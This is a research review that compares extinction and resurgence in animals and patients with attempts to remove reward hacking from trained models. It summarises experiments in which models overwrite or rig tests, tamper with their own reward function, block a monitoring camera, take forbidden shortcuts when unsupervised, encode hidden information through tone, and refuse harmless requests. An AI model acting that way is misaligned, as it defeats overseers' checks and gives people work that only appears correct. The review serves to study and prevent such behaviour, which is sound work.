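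Extinguished behaviour can also return when an alternative behaviour is no longer rewarded, which is called resurgence. This matters in clinics because therapists often combine extinction with rewards for an alternative. In functional communication training, for example, a patient who used to hit people to get attention learns to ask for it. *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* describes one patient whose destructive behaviour fell from 7.3 to 1.3 responses a minute under one schedule of reward and from 5.7 to 1.1 under another.

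Therapists can't reward every request forever, so they later thin the schedule of rewards. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* found that destructive behaviour resurged in 19 of 25 cases, or 76 percent. That is about three times the share of cases with bursts in the 1995 review, but the two figures use different baselines. Behaviour counts as resurgent if it exceeds its level in the previous step of treatment, when it was already low, whereas a burst has to exceed the level from before treatment.

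*Resurgence during treatment challenges* describes the same effect in laboratory pigeons that had switched from pecking a key to pressing a treadle. When the experimenters quickly reduced how often the treadle produced a reward, two of the three birds pecked the key again, though less than when the treadle rewards stopped entirely.

A harsher test withholds reward for the old behaviour and the alternative at the same time, as when a child asks for a tablet with a flat battery. *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* compares several studies that used this test. It counts only the first three sessions, because resurgence may fade as extinction continues. The therapists had also stopped giving occasional free rewards during the test. Those rewards might have caused reinstatement, in which an unearned reward brings the old behaviour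 back.

Even when rewarding an alternative behaviour works, the extra rewards may add to the reinforcement that sustains the problem behaviour, because they arrive in the same setting (Nevin et al., 2016). According to *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction are significantly correlated*, rewarding an alternative without extinction sometimes succeeds, but reward-based treatment often depends on extinction to work.

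### Why the old association survives

An error-correcting rule overwrites the old association, so by itself it explains why a behaviour fades when reward stops but not why it later returns. The leading explanation for the return is that animals sort their experience into situations. When reward suddenly stops, the animal infers that it has entered a new situation in which the behaviour doesn't pay off. It learns about the new situation and keeps what it knew about the old one. In 2007 Redish and colleagues built this idea into a reinforcement-learning model that could create new states when rewards fell short of expectation. In 2010 Gershman, Blei and Niv recast it as inference about latent causes, the hidden sources that generate what the animal observes.

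In the version by Song and colleagues, the learner assigns each trial to a cause. Before it takes in the details of a trial at time t, its beliefs are

P(old cause) ∝ Σ e^(−k(t − t_j)) + b

P(new cause) ∝ α

The sum runs over the earlier trials t_j that the learner assigned to that old cause, so a cause is more probable if it was active often and recently. The constant k sets how quickly old trials lose weight, b keeps the probability of a long-absent cause from falling to zero, and α sets how readily the learner infers a new cause. The learner updates V, the predicted chance of a shock under each cause, by the same error-correcting rule as before. Its overall prediction is the average of V over the causes, weighted by how probable it currently considers each one.

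With the paper's settings, three shocks raise V for the original cause from 0.05 to 0.79. When the tone then comes without a shock, that outcome has a probability of only 0.21 under the original cause and 0.95 under a new one, which favours a new cause by more than four to one. The model assigns further trials without a shock to the new, safe cause, so V for the dangerous one stays at 0.79.

Suppose that at the end of extinction the learner gives the dangerous cause a probability of 10 percent, and so expects a shock with a probability of about 8 percent. After a month, both causes are about equally distant in time. If the learner now considers them equally likely, it expects a shock with a probability of 40 percent, although neither association has changed.

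If this account is right, removing the shocks gradually should keep the learner in one situation, where it has to revise the old association. Gershman and colleagues tested this in the same series of experiments. During extinction, some rats received five shocks at widening intervals, on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. Others received five at narrowing intervals, on trials 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15. Both groups then had nine trials without shocks. Fear returned less in the rats whose shocks had become less frequent, even though the two sequences differed only on trials 3 and 13.

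The experiment is better evidence for the general idea than for any particular model of it. The original latent-cause model could not reproduce the difference between the two groups. Song and colleagues added assumptions until their version could, and tuned its settings to match the results. Even then, it reproduced only the ranking of the conditions. In the simulation, fear fell slightly after the shocks that became more frequent, whereas in the rats it rose.

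Song and colleagues also cite experiments in which occasional reinforcement during extinction eliminated spontaneous recovery in people. Occasional reinforcement may therefore prolong a behaviour but, if it tapers off, make the behaviour less likely to return once it has declined.

### Long training and habit

Animals trained extensively on a rewarded behaviour adjust more slowly when the reward no longer depends on what they do. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) reproduced this effect in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, using a simulated agent with two small neural networks. A control network chooses the actions. A habit network learns a simplified version of what the control network usually does, and the agent incurs a KL penalty whenever its choices depart from those habits.

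The agent could press a lever, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, or take leisure, which always gave 0.1. This first phase lasted 100 to 2,000 trials. For the next 750 trials, the lever gave no reward. In one version leisure still gave 0.1, and in the other it gave either 0.1 or 1.1 with equal probability. The longer the first phase had lasted, the more the agent was still pressing the lever at the end. Disabling the habit network weakened this effect, much as damage to a brain region associated with habits partly protects rats from it.

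This is the pull towards a reference model described in the previous section, except that here the reference is learned during training. The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of its strength. The penalty's weight was 0.1, so when the reward for leisure is 0.1, training can lower the log-odds of pressing by at most 1 from the habit network's log-odds. If the habit network presses 99 percent of the time, the agent settles at 97 percent. When the reward for leisure averages 0.6, the log-odds can fall by 6 and the agent settles at about 20 percent.

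Those figures assume that the habit network does not change. In the simulation, it keeps learning from the control network, so its pull weakens as the agent's behaviour changes. The fixed reference models common in language-model training do not adapt. The simulation also used networks with only five hidden units each, and Moskovitz and colleagues chose the task because the effect in animals was already known. The simulation shows that such a mechanism can produce persistence, but not how much to expect in a large model.

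### Behaviour that supplies its own reward

Some behaviour produces its own reward, which psychologists call automatic reinforcement. In *‘People should be allowed to do what they like’*, autistic adults discuss stimming, which includes repetitive movements such as hand flapping and rocking. Most of them described it as comfortable or calming in itself. Ignoring such behaviour does not extinguish it, because the person still gets the sensation.

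The same behaviour can have different reinforcers in different people. Iwata, Pace and colleagues (1994), in *What makes extinction work*, studied three children with developmental disabilities who banged their heads. Assessments indicated that one child did it for attention from adults, another to escape from lessons, and the third for the sensation itself. The researchers tried different forms of extinction, switching treatment on and off to see whether the behaviour changed with it. According to a summary on a training site, Behaviorist Book Club's *What makes extinction work*, extinction worked only when it withheld the reinforcer that the assessment had identified. Ending a lesson to withhold attention, for instance, would reward a child who wanted to escape the lesson. The sample is small, but the comparison is strong because it varied the form of extinction while the behaviour looked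 the same.

The four learners in *Kind Extinction* had tantrums to get out of tasks or to obtain things they wanted, at average rates of 0.47 to 1.25 a minute. The therapists withheld those outcomes but responded to the tantrums with warmth. The tantrums still declined, because attention was not sustaining them.

When the reinforcer is a sensation, a therapist can try to remove it. Arnold Rincover developed this method, called sensory extinction, in the late 1970s. For example, if a child spins a plate for the sound it makes on a hard table, the therapist can carpet the table so that the child can still spin the plate but no longer hears the sound. The method depends on finding the right sensation and being able to mask it, and the feeling of rocking or humming is hard to mask.

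Therapists may then block or interrupt the behaviour. In response interruption and redirection, which Ahearn and colleagues tested on vocal stereotypy (repetitive sounds or speech) in 2007, a therapist interrupts the vocalising and prompts the child to say something appropriate. Interruption cuts the sensation short, but the procedure isn't pure extinction because the prompts may also be unpleasant enough to act as a punishment, and appropriate speech may earn praise.

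The evidence on treating stereotypy consists largely of small studies. *Effectiveness of Non-Pharmacological Interventions on Stereotyped and Repetitive Behaviors of Pre-school Children* includes 12 case studies with a total of 39 participants. The treatments ranged from interruption to brushing and music. Almost all of them reduced stereotypy, though two had both positive and negative effects. The mixture of treatments makes it hard to say how well interruption works by itself.

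A reduction may also depend on a cue. In *Stimulus Control Procedure for Reducing Vocal Stereotypies in an Autistic Child*, therapists interrupted a child's vocal stereotypy when a red card was present and allowed it when a green card was. The child later vocalised less with the red card than with the green card or no card. The treatment aimed to produce this difference, but an observer who saw the child only with the red card would have overestimated the reduction.

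People disagree about whether therapists should reduce such behaviour at all. *Response Interruption and Redirection for Stereotypy* says that the behaviour often helps autistic people to regulate emotion or express joy, and that critics object to treating harmless behaviour as a disorder. It also says that reducing the behaviour may be warranted when it threatens someone's safety, learning or quality of life.

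### Where the comparison with trained models holds

Gradient updates do not themselves produce an extinction burst, because an unrewarded hack that scores below its group's average becomes less probable from the first step. Even the latent-cause model of Song and colleagues produced a rise in fear at the start of extinction only because they had given the simulated animals a tendency to repeat their last action. A jump in the hack rate just after a trainer withholds reward therefore needs another explanation, such as partial credit or a version of the hack that the monitor misses. A language model might still retry a failed hack several times within one long rollout, which would resemble a burst but would come from habits the model already had.

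Spontaneous recovery has no direct counterpart in models. A model's weights do not change while nobody is training it, so under the same conditions it will hack as often after a month in storage as it did before. Later training can still bring the hack back.

Intermittent reward, by contrast, applies directly to reinforcement learning, because a monitor that misses some hacks rewards them on an irregular schedule. True extinction begins only when the monitor is fixed, and the earlier intermittent reward may then slow the decline in hacking. The arithmetic above suggests that whether it does depends on the learning rule.

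Context also matters for a language model, where the counterpart of the chamber is the prompt, the available tools and the kind of task. The model's behaviour can differ between these contexts without it inferring a latent cause, if updates on one kind of input have little effect on its behaviour on another. When a trainer has removed a hack under altered conditions, such as a new system prompt (the standing instructions placed before each task), Bouton's design suggests also measuring the hack rate under the original conditions, with the loophole open.

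Resurgence is a reason to test the model on problems it can no longer solve without hacking. The greedy agent in the previous section went back to its hack when the intended solution became less valuable, and a low hack rate on easy problems would not rule out the model doing the same.

The result from Iwata and colleagues applies to any reward with several parts. Suppose that overwriting the tests also makes an answer shorter, and that the reward includes a bonus for brevity. If the trainer removed only the reward for passed tests, the brevity bonus might sustain the hack, as might a bonus for novelty. To find out which part sustains it, the trainer could start separate runs from the same hacking checkpoint, remove a different part of the reward in each, and see where the hack rate falls.

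## Experiments in which a learned hack stops paying

The direct way to test whether withholding reward removes hacking is to take a system that already hacks, stop the hack from earning reward, and continue training. Few published experiments do this. The two that come closest both greatly reduced hacking, but one used a toy gridworld and the other dealt with faults of style, such as padding and needless refusals. In most of the experiments that seem to be evidence against withholding reward as a remedy, some version of the hack still earned reward, or the hacking had never depended on reward in that environment.

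The five conditions for removal help distinguish these cases: the trigger occurs in training, the model tries an alternative, the alternative earns more reward, the algorithm turns that difference into an update, and the update generalises.

### An agent that unlearned a gridworld hack

The unlearning test in *MONA* uses Camera Dropbox, a grid, usually four cells by four, with an agent, two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The hack is to block the camera's view with one box and then get both boxes into the hole unseen. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the hack earns at least 1.5, while the intended solution always earns less than 1.

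Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action *a* in each state *s* that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards

The reward for the second box therefore counts in favour of the earlier move that blocked the camera. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) instead maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the reward that arrives immediately and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. A move that pays off only in the future gets credit for it only if the overseer approves of the move.

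In this experiment, the researchers used a calculation as the overseer. They worked out the best policy under a reward that gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box, then derived the approval score from that policy's expected reward in each state. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward and does not bring the intended result closer, so the agent has little reason to do it under this score.

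In the unlearning test, the researchers started with a neural-network policy that always hacked and trained it with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. It learned to push in a single box about as fast as a fresh agent. They ran three trials and published the one with the highest observed reward, but describe all three as qualitatively similar.

MONA withheld reward from only part of the hack. The preparatory steps no longer received credit for the later reward, but the second box still earned a reward of 1 when it went in. The approval score also rewarded progress towards the intended solution at every step. The experiment therefore combined extinction with reward for an alternative, much as functional communication training does with patients.

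Among agents trained from scratch, those without an approval score had to take more of the future into account before they could solve the task. They also hacked less than those that received a very noisy approval score. The approval therefore probably mattered more for teaching the intended solution than for removing the hack, although nobody ran this comparison on an agent that already hacked.

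Unlearning took no longer than learning, which is a little surprising because a saturated policy should change slowly. One possible reason is that MONA gives feedback on each step. Suppose the agent makes the intended move 1 percent of the time and needs ten such moves in a row. It would almost never complete the intended solution, so a reward for the complete solution would teach it almost nothing. Feedback on each step can reinforce those rare moves separately. The starting policy may also have been less saturated than "always hacks" suggests, since a policy can hack in every episode and still give some probability to other moves.

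The test did not include a return to ordinary training. Ordinary training from scratch produces the hack in this environment, so an agent that had unlearned the hack would probably relearn it. It is unknown whether that agent would relearn it faster than a new agent learns it.

The result also has limited implications for language models, because MONA only helps with hacks that need at least two steps, where an early step sets up a later reward. When a model overwrites the tests and submits its code in a single answer, the reward is immediate, so MONA does not withhold it. *MONA* acknowledges this limit and gives the example of an agent that hard-codes the expected outputs of the tests it can see.

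The withheld reward can also reach the agent through the approval score. In one of the language-model tasks, the agent rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan based on its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, which means the agent can earn more reward by conveying nationality in the summary. MONA agents did not learn to do this when the approval score was independent of the final decision. But when the researchers calculated approval by having a frozen model decide on the loan and scoring the outcome, the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. The approval score now rewarded the hack, so the third condition no longer held.

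### Withholding compared with three other treatments

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) directly compared withholding reward with other ways to remove a hack from a language model. The hacks came from training against a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to score responses. A language model can raise its score with features that only tend to go with good answers, such as length. It may then pad its answers, or refuse harmless requests because refusals used to score well for safety.

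To stop paying for these features, the researchers first had to identify them, and they wanted a method that works without access to the original reward model. They assumed that training had changed the baseline model π₀ into the final model π_E according to

π_E(response) ∝ π₀(response) · exp(R(response)/β)

so that the implied reward R is high for responses that training made more common. To estimate R, they trained a network on sets of five responses to the same prompt, one from the final model and four from the baseline. The network learned to give the highest score to the response from the final model. When they checked it against five known reward models, its rankings correlated with the real ones at 0.81 to 0.89.

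The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the reward network's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The last layer of the reward network is linear, so the total score is a sum of contributions from these features. The researchers marked a feature as hacking if its contribution on known examples of hacking was positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level. This takes roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples. They found 22 such features for padded answers, including restatement and unnecessary caveats, and 19 for excessive caution, including stock refusals.

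The total reward now splits into a clean part and a hacking part. The first treatment optimises only the clean part. This is extinction, because the hacking features earn nothing and carry no penalty. The second optimises the clean part minus the hacking part. The third maximises the clean part under a ceiling on the average hacking part, with a penalty that grows automatically whenever the model exceeds the ceiling. In the fourth, which is supervised, the model writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tune it on the one with the best balance of clean and hacking reward, provided its hacking part is small.

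The table gives results for three kinds of hacking. The first two columns of figures come from a synthetic setting with a known true reward, the third from padded answers, and the last from excessive caution.

| Treatment | True reward | Gap between proxy and true reward | Rate of responses both longer and worse than alternatives | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the hacking model) | 3.52 | 1.86 | 0.42 | 23.4% |
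| Rewarding only the clean part | 4.21 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 10.8% |
| Subtracting the hacking part | 4.38 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 8.2% |
| Setting a ceiling on the hacking part | 4.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 8.8% |
| Fine-tuning on clean responses | 4.12 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 11.5% |

Withholding reward cut the gap by two thirds and the other two measures of hacking by half or slightly more. These reductions were 81 to 86 percent as large as those from subtracting the hacking part, depending on the measure. Withholding did not make the model less safe, as the model still refused 90.8 percent of harmful requests, compared with 89.8 percent before. Five more general methods, such as a stronger KL penalty or a penalty on length, left gaps of 1.08 to 1.55 in the synthetic setting.

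The figures for the four treatments have no error bars, so the small differences between subtraction and the ceiling mean little. Beigi and colleagues rank fine-tuning on clean responses last of the four, yet they list it with the highest win rate, 71.8 percent, when answers of equal length are compared. They highlight the ceiling method's 68.5 percent as the best. One of the two figures may be a misprint.

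The experiment probably understates what complete withholding would do, partly because the researchers could withhold only the hacking part of the reward they had identified. When they used that part to tell hacked responses from clean ones, it ranked a random hacked response above a random clean one 86 to 91 percent of the time. Some of the features it missed presumably stayed in the clean part and continued to earn reward.

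The second is the KL penalty. Training under the clean reward penalised the model for moving away from π_E, the model that hacks. By the earlier two-option formula, a wider reward gap moves the model further under the same penalty. Subtracting the hacking part widens the gap, which may explain some of subtraction's advantage. The formula is only a rough guide here because the researchers adjusted the penalty's weight during training to hold the total drift near a target.

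Padding and caution are easier to remove than a hack that a model either commits or doesn't. A model that pads its answers still pads some less than others, so almost every batch contains a shorter answer to reinforce. The supervised treatment also needs this variety, because at least one of the sixteen responses must be fairly clean. A model that overwrites the tests in every answer would give neither method a clean response to train on.

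It is also unclear how much hacking remained. The comparison does not include a model that never hacked, so some of the 10.8 percent of refusals after withholding may be ordinary mistakes. And the researchers did not restore the old reward to see how fast the padding returned.

### When honest work earns too little

The two small models in *From Rebound to Remedy* went through something like an extinction on their own. They stopped rewriting the tests when their rewrites failed, solved problems honestly from about step 10 to step 25, and then went back to rewriting the tests with a version that always passed. Both models showed this pattern with all five random seeds.

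The researchers suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest solving earned so little reward, and they tested this in two ways. They first replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. One model, Phi-4-mini, then continued to solve problems honestly and never returned to hacking. The other, Llama-3.2-3B, still returned to hacking, but it also solved fewer problems.

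In the second test they limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. This test gives better evidence than the first because the problems stayed the same and only the reinforcement for correct answers changed. The result fits the account of resurgence in animals.

Neither test withheld reward from a hack that worked, because the successful rewrite still earned full reward whenever a model found it. The early decline was therefore seen only in a version of the hack that had never earned reward in this training. Still, the experiment suggests that, as a precaution, a trainer who wants to remove a hack could start with problems the model can often solve. Easier problems help with the second condition, because honest attempts are more likely to appear, and with the third, because those attempts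 earn more reward.

A trainer who patches one loophole may also leave another version of the hack that still earns reward. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulates how societies close loopholes in their rules. A model trains to score highly under a set of rules, while patches close the loopholes it exploits. In five environments, the researchers extended this process from 10 rounds to 100. Scores peaked early in most environments, but the total number of loopholes the model had discovered kept rising until the end.

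The count is a running total and can only rise, so it does not by itself show that patching failed. The model's behaviour after the patches is more informative. In the environments about pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, the model adapted its answers to the wording of the patches but kept the underlying exploit. Many patches prohibited the visible form of the exploit without addressing its mechanism.

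Some of the later answers scored poorly and still contained the same exploit, for at least two possible reasons. The disguised exploit may have received slightly more reward than the honest alternatives that the model tried, in which case the third condition did not hold. Or the exploit may have stopped increasing the reward but persisted because of earlier training. Distinguishing these explanations would require fixing the reward so that no version of the exploit could increase it, then continuing training from the same model.

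### A rare hack that grows when it pays

An intervention that brings the hack rate close to zero may not have solved the problem. *Countdown-Code* shows that very little of a hack is enough to start it again. In this environment, the model has to combine a set of numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It can edit both the file with the problem and the file with the test, so it can earn the reward by finding the expression, changing the target to something easier, or making the test return "true" whatever the answer.

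The researchers first trained eight language models in this environment with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the others on solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They had kept all 15,599 solutions that passed the test, of which about 1.2 percent (fewer than 200) had passed by hacking.

After this fine-tuning, the models almost never hacked. But when reinforcement learning started, with the loophole open, most of them began hacking within 100 steps. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 96 percent of its answers when it always chose its most likely output. However, Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent.

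This was closer to a test of relearning than of withholding, because the hack earned full reward the whole time. The fine-tuned and original models both started with hack rates near zero, but most of the fine-tuned models went on to hack when the originals had not. The same fine-tuning without the hacked solutions did not have this effect, so those solutions caused the difference. A model that used to hack and now does so in 1 percent of its answers could be in a similar position. At that rate, about 15 percent of groups of sixteen rollouts would contain at least one hack. If a loophole reopened, the model would soon exploit it and training would reinforce the hack.

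A further comparison used 2,000 fine-tuning solutions each time, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. In all three small models tested, hacking returned later with 5 percent hacks than with the larger shares. In two of them, the hack rate also levelled off lower, at about 19 and 40 percent, compared with 45 to 52 percent for the larger shares. The third model's hack rate reached about 80 percent whatever the share.

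Hacking also becomes harder to remove as it grows. Some of the models stopped producing correct solutions that they had previously been able to produce. If the trainer then withheld the reward for hacking, these models would have fewer correct solutions to learn from than before they hacked, so the second and third conditions would be less likely to hold.

*Countdown-Code* comes closer to withholding in its test of penalties on Qwen2.5-7B. A correct solution earned 1, an honest failure earned 0 and a hack earned 1 − p, with p set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even the largest penalty left a hack with more reward than an honest failure, so the penalties withheld part of the reward rather than punishing the hack. All three brought hacking below 20 percent, and larger penalties reduced it more.

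Under the earlier inequality, a hack can become uncommon even if it still earns a reward of 0.75. The environment can detect tampering perfectly by comparing the files before and after, so honest solving earns more whenever its success rate is above 1 − p, which is 75 percent for the smallest penalty. The model reached about 78 percent when its fine-tuning data contained no hacks, which suggests that it could meet even this requirement once it had learned the task.

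However, the penalties applied from the start of reinforcement learning, when the model had seen hacks but rarely produced them. The experiment therefore shows that partial withholding can keep a seeded hack from taking over, but not how it would have affected the model that hacked in 96 percent of its answers. The researchers also discuss complete withholding, where p is 1 and only correct solutions earn reward, but they did not test it. In most real tasks, it would require a way to check during training whether every answer is correct.

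### Whether the removal carries over to other tasks

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, beginning with one that rewarded flattery. In a new task, the resulting models rewrote their own reward function a small share of the time, which was the most serious hack. Retraining a model not to exploit the earlier tasks made this tampering less common, even though the retraining did not cover the new task, but did not eliminate it.

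The later results from *Countdown-Code* are similar. After training Qwen2.5-7B in the arithmetic environment, the researchers tested it on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. They showed the model up to three tests for each problem and hid the rest. A monitor identified some of the solutions that passed the visible tests as hacks, usually because the code contained the expected outputs. Hacks made up 3 percent of these passing solutions for the original model and 38 percent after training with the hack fully rewarded. As the penalty in the arithmetic environment increased, the share fell to 15 percent. On a second set of problems, from LeetCode, it fell from 14 to 3 percent.

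Withholding part of the reward in one environment reduced a different hack in another, but the rate on HumanEval was still five times that of the original model. Some of that increase may come from the fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions rather than from reinforcement learning. The monitor's labels are also imperfect. After correcting for chance, their agreement with human labels was between 0.60 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

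### Hacking that no reward in the experiment taught

Hacking can increase even when training never rewards a hack. Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with visible tests, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write a special case for the wrong one. When a system prompt encouraged such special cases, the model hacked in 28 percent of its answers. The researchers discarded all the hacks, checked the remaining answers by hand, and fine-tuned the model on them with the encouraging prompt removed. The model then hacked more than before on new problems of the same kind. Fine-tuning on honest answers reduced hacking when the researchers left the encouraging prompt in the training data.

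The likely explanation is the reasoning that preceded the honest answers. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, about a third stated an intention to pass them, and a fifth pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. Trained without the prompt that had elicited such thoughts, the model may have learned to produce them unprompted and sometimes act on them. Training on the answers without the reasoning would have tested this explanation, but the researchers did not try it.

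This was supervised training on a filtered set of answers, so it resembles dropping more than withholding, and the fourth condition did not hold. The result also depended on how much the model hacked to begin with. The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates.

The experiment points to a risk for reinforcement learning. If a model considers a hack, rejects it and solves the problem, GRPO reinforces the reasoning about the hack along with the solution, because every token in the response gets the same advantage. Reinforcing such responses would still be progress for a model that always hacks, but it could make the last few percent of hacking harder to remove.

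Models can also have a tendency to exploit an environment before they are trained in it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small safety tests from 2017, into text that language models can act on. Each of the tests for hacking has an observed reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. The models received no training in these environments and no description of the goal. In one environment, a short cut through a forbidden area carries no penalty when the supervisor is absent. All four models took the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4.

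In a boat race where the agent should complete laps of a small track, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single reward tile, like the boat in CoastRunners. Its observed reward averaged 9.4, while a version of Qwen3 that reasons at length completed laps and averaged 24.1. The third condition therefore held from the start, since the intended solution already earned more than the hack, but the test had no way to update the model based on that difference.

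This may not all be reward hacking, because a model that does not know the goal may have misunderstood the task. One Qwen3 model got an excellent hidden score in a test of whether agents resist interruption, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect. To test this explanation, Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen3 model, which had done badly in the boat race, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half the 48.4 scored by the version that completed laps without being told to. Ignorance of the goal therefore seems to explain much of the poor performance, though perhaps not all of it.

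They also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward, which widened the gap between that reward and the hidden score. The models were competent enough from the start to find a strategy that earned some reward, and they settled on it before they discovered the safer one. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor a bonus for varied behaviour solved the problem. The unwanted strategies still earned observed reward, so this did not test extinction, but it suggests that the second condition can be hard to meet even when a trainer encourages exploration.

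An accident in the loan experiments of *MONA* also shows that the outcome depends on what a model tries. A monitor was supposed to penalise the agent for mentioning nationality in its summaries, but because of a sign error in one run, the agent would have earned extra reward for doing so. It still did not mention nationality, probably because the model was already inclined to leave it out and hardly ever produced a summary that the bonus could reinforce.

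## Behaviour kept up by intrinsic reward

A hack that no longer earns task reward can still earn intrinsic reward, such as a bonus for novelty or confidence. The closest human counterpart is automatic reinforcement, although a therapist often can't change the source of the reward as a trainer can.

### The condition for survival

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give the usual formula for the total reward at each step, which is

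r = e + λi

where e is the extrinsic reward, i is the intrinsic reward and λ is the weight on the intrinsic part. Let H stand for the hack and A for the intended solution. Training favours the hack as long as e_H + λi_H is larger than e_A + λi_A. Withholding the task reward sets e_H to zero, so the hack survives if

λ(i_H − i_A) > e_A

For the hack to persist, its advantage in intrinsic reward over the intended solution, multiplied by the weight on intrinsic reward, must exceed the task reward for the intended solution. This condition does not depend on how much reward the hack used to earn.

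Suppose that passing the tests earns a reward of 1, that honest attempts pass 20 percent of the time (so e_A is 0.2), and that the intrinsic reward is for confidence. The model has written its hack thousands of times and writes it confidently, so the hack gets an intrinsic reward of 0.9, while honest attempts get 0.4. With λ at 0.5, the hack earns 1.45 in total and an honest attempt earns 0.40 on average. When the trainer withholds the test reward from the hack, its total falls by more than two thirds, to 0.45. This is still more than an honest attempt earns, so training still favours the hack. The trainer could reverse this by cutting λ below 0.4 or by choosing problems that the model solves honestly more than 25 percent of the time.

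Under GRPO, reducing λ helps less than the inequality implies. When every honest attempt in a group fails, all the rollouts earn zero from the task and differ only in the bonus. If the trainer adds the two rewards together before computing advantages, dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. In a group of twelve hacks and four honest failures, with the bonuses above, each hack gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73, whether λ is 0.5 or 0.005. Even a very small bonus can therefore determine what the model learns on the hardest problems.

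### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that last

A count-based bonus rewards the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. A common form is 1/√N on the Nth visit. Suppose λ is still 0.5, the intended solution is still worth 0.2, and the agent has tried that solution so often that its bonus is negligible. The hack's weighted bonus, λ/√N, then falls below 0.2 on the seventh visit. If the intended solution were worth only 0.02, this would take until the 626th visit. In both cases the bonus eventually becomes too small to sustain the hack, so withholding the extrinsic reward works after a delay.

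This assumes that repeating the hack counts as returning to the same state. It did not for the Pokémon Red agent, because its animated surroundings kept counting as new. Some of the bonuses that Hou and colleagues review compare a state only with others from the same episode. These bonuses fade during an episode but reset in the next, so further training does not exhaust them.

A curiosity bonus pays for surprise instead. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the squared error of a network that predicts what the agent will see next:

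i = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here f is the prediction from the current observation x and the action a, and φ(x′) is a condensed description of the next observation. As the network learns, its error on predictable events falls, and so does the bonus. For a random source, the bonus can't fall below a certain minimum. If a pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25, however long the network trains.

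Even without random sources, curiosity can sustain behaviour that seems to depend on the score. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. With one choice of φ, the agents outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games, although points were never part of their reward. In Breakout, hitting bricks produces patterns that are harder to predict, and losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall, so the agent learned to stay alive and keep hitting bricks. If a trainer had also rewarded points and then stopped, the curiosity bonus would have kept reinforcing the same play.

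The researchers had not seen agents get stuck on randomness in these games, so they built a demonstration in a nine-room maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

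The original result fits the inequality and is milder than the retelling in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), in which the agent switches channels forever instead of moving. The television's bonus doesn't shrink, but e_A grows once the agent reaches the goal regularly, and e_A may then exceed the bonus. Until it does, the television mainly keeps the agent from trying the alternative.

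Researchers have since looked for bonuses that don't reward noise. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) trains φ to give neighbouring frames similar descriptions, so that random images all end up near one average, which is easy to predict. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) estimates how much of the error learning cannot remove and subtracts it from the bonus. In small grids of rooms, an ordinary curious agent visited far fewer states when it could switch on a television, but the television hardly affected the agent with the corrected bonus.

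Hou and colleagues object that it is very hard to tell irreducible noise from ignorance. Most methods, they argue, need either strong assumptions about the environment or so much data that noise dominates the early exploration. They pay for learning progress instead:

i = (expected error of the previous predictor) − (error of the current predictor)

The bonus compares the predictor's errors before and after an update, both on a logarithmic scale, and a second network estimates the expected error. On a random screen, the error is about the same before and after the update, so the bonus averages roughly zero. If the predictor can learn what it is shown, the bonus is positive until it has done so and then fades to zero, as a count-based bonus also does over time.

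Their proof that the bonus is zero exactly when the predictor has learned nothing assumes independent Gaussian noise. In their experiments, agents with this bonus explored more of a 3D maze than agents with rival bonuses, and earned more extrinsic reward in Atari games. The researchers still described robust exploration around such noise as an open problem in 2025. If an agent trained from the start with a new bonus stays away from the screen, that also shows prevention. It doesn't show how quickly an agent that already watches the screen would leave after the bonus changed.

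### Language models that supply their own reward

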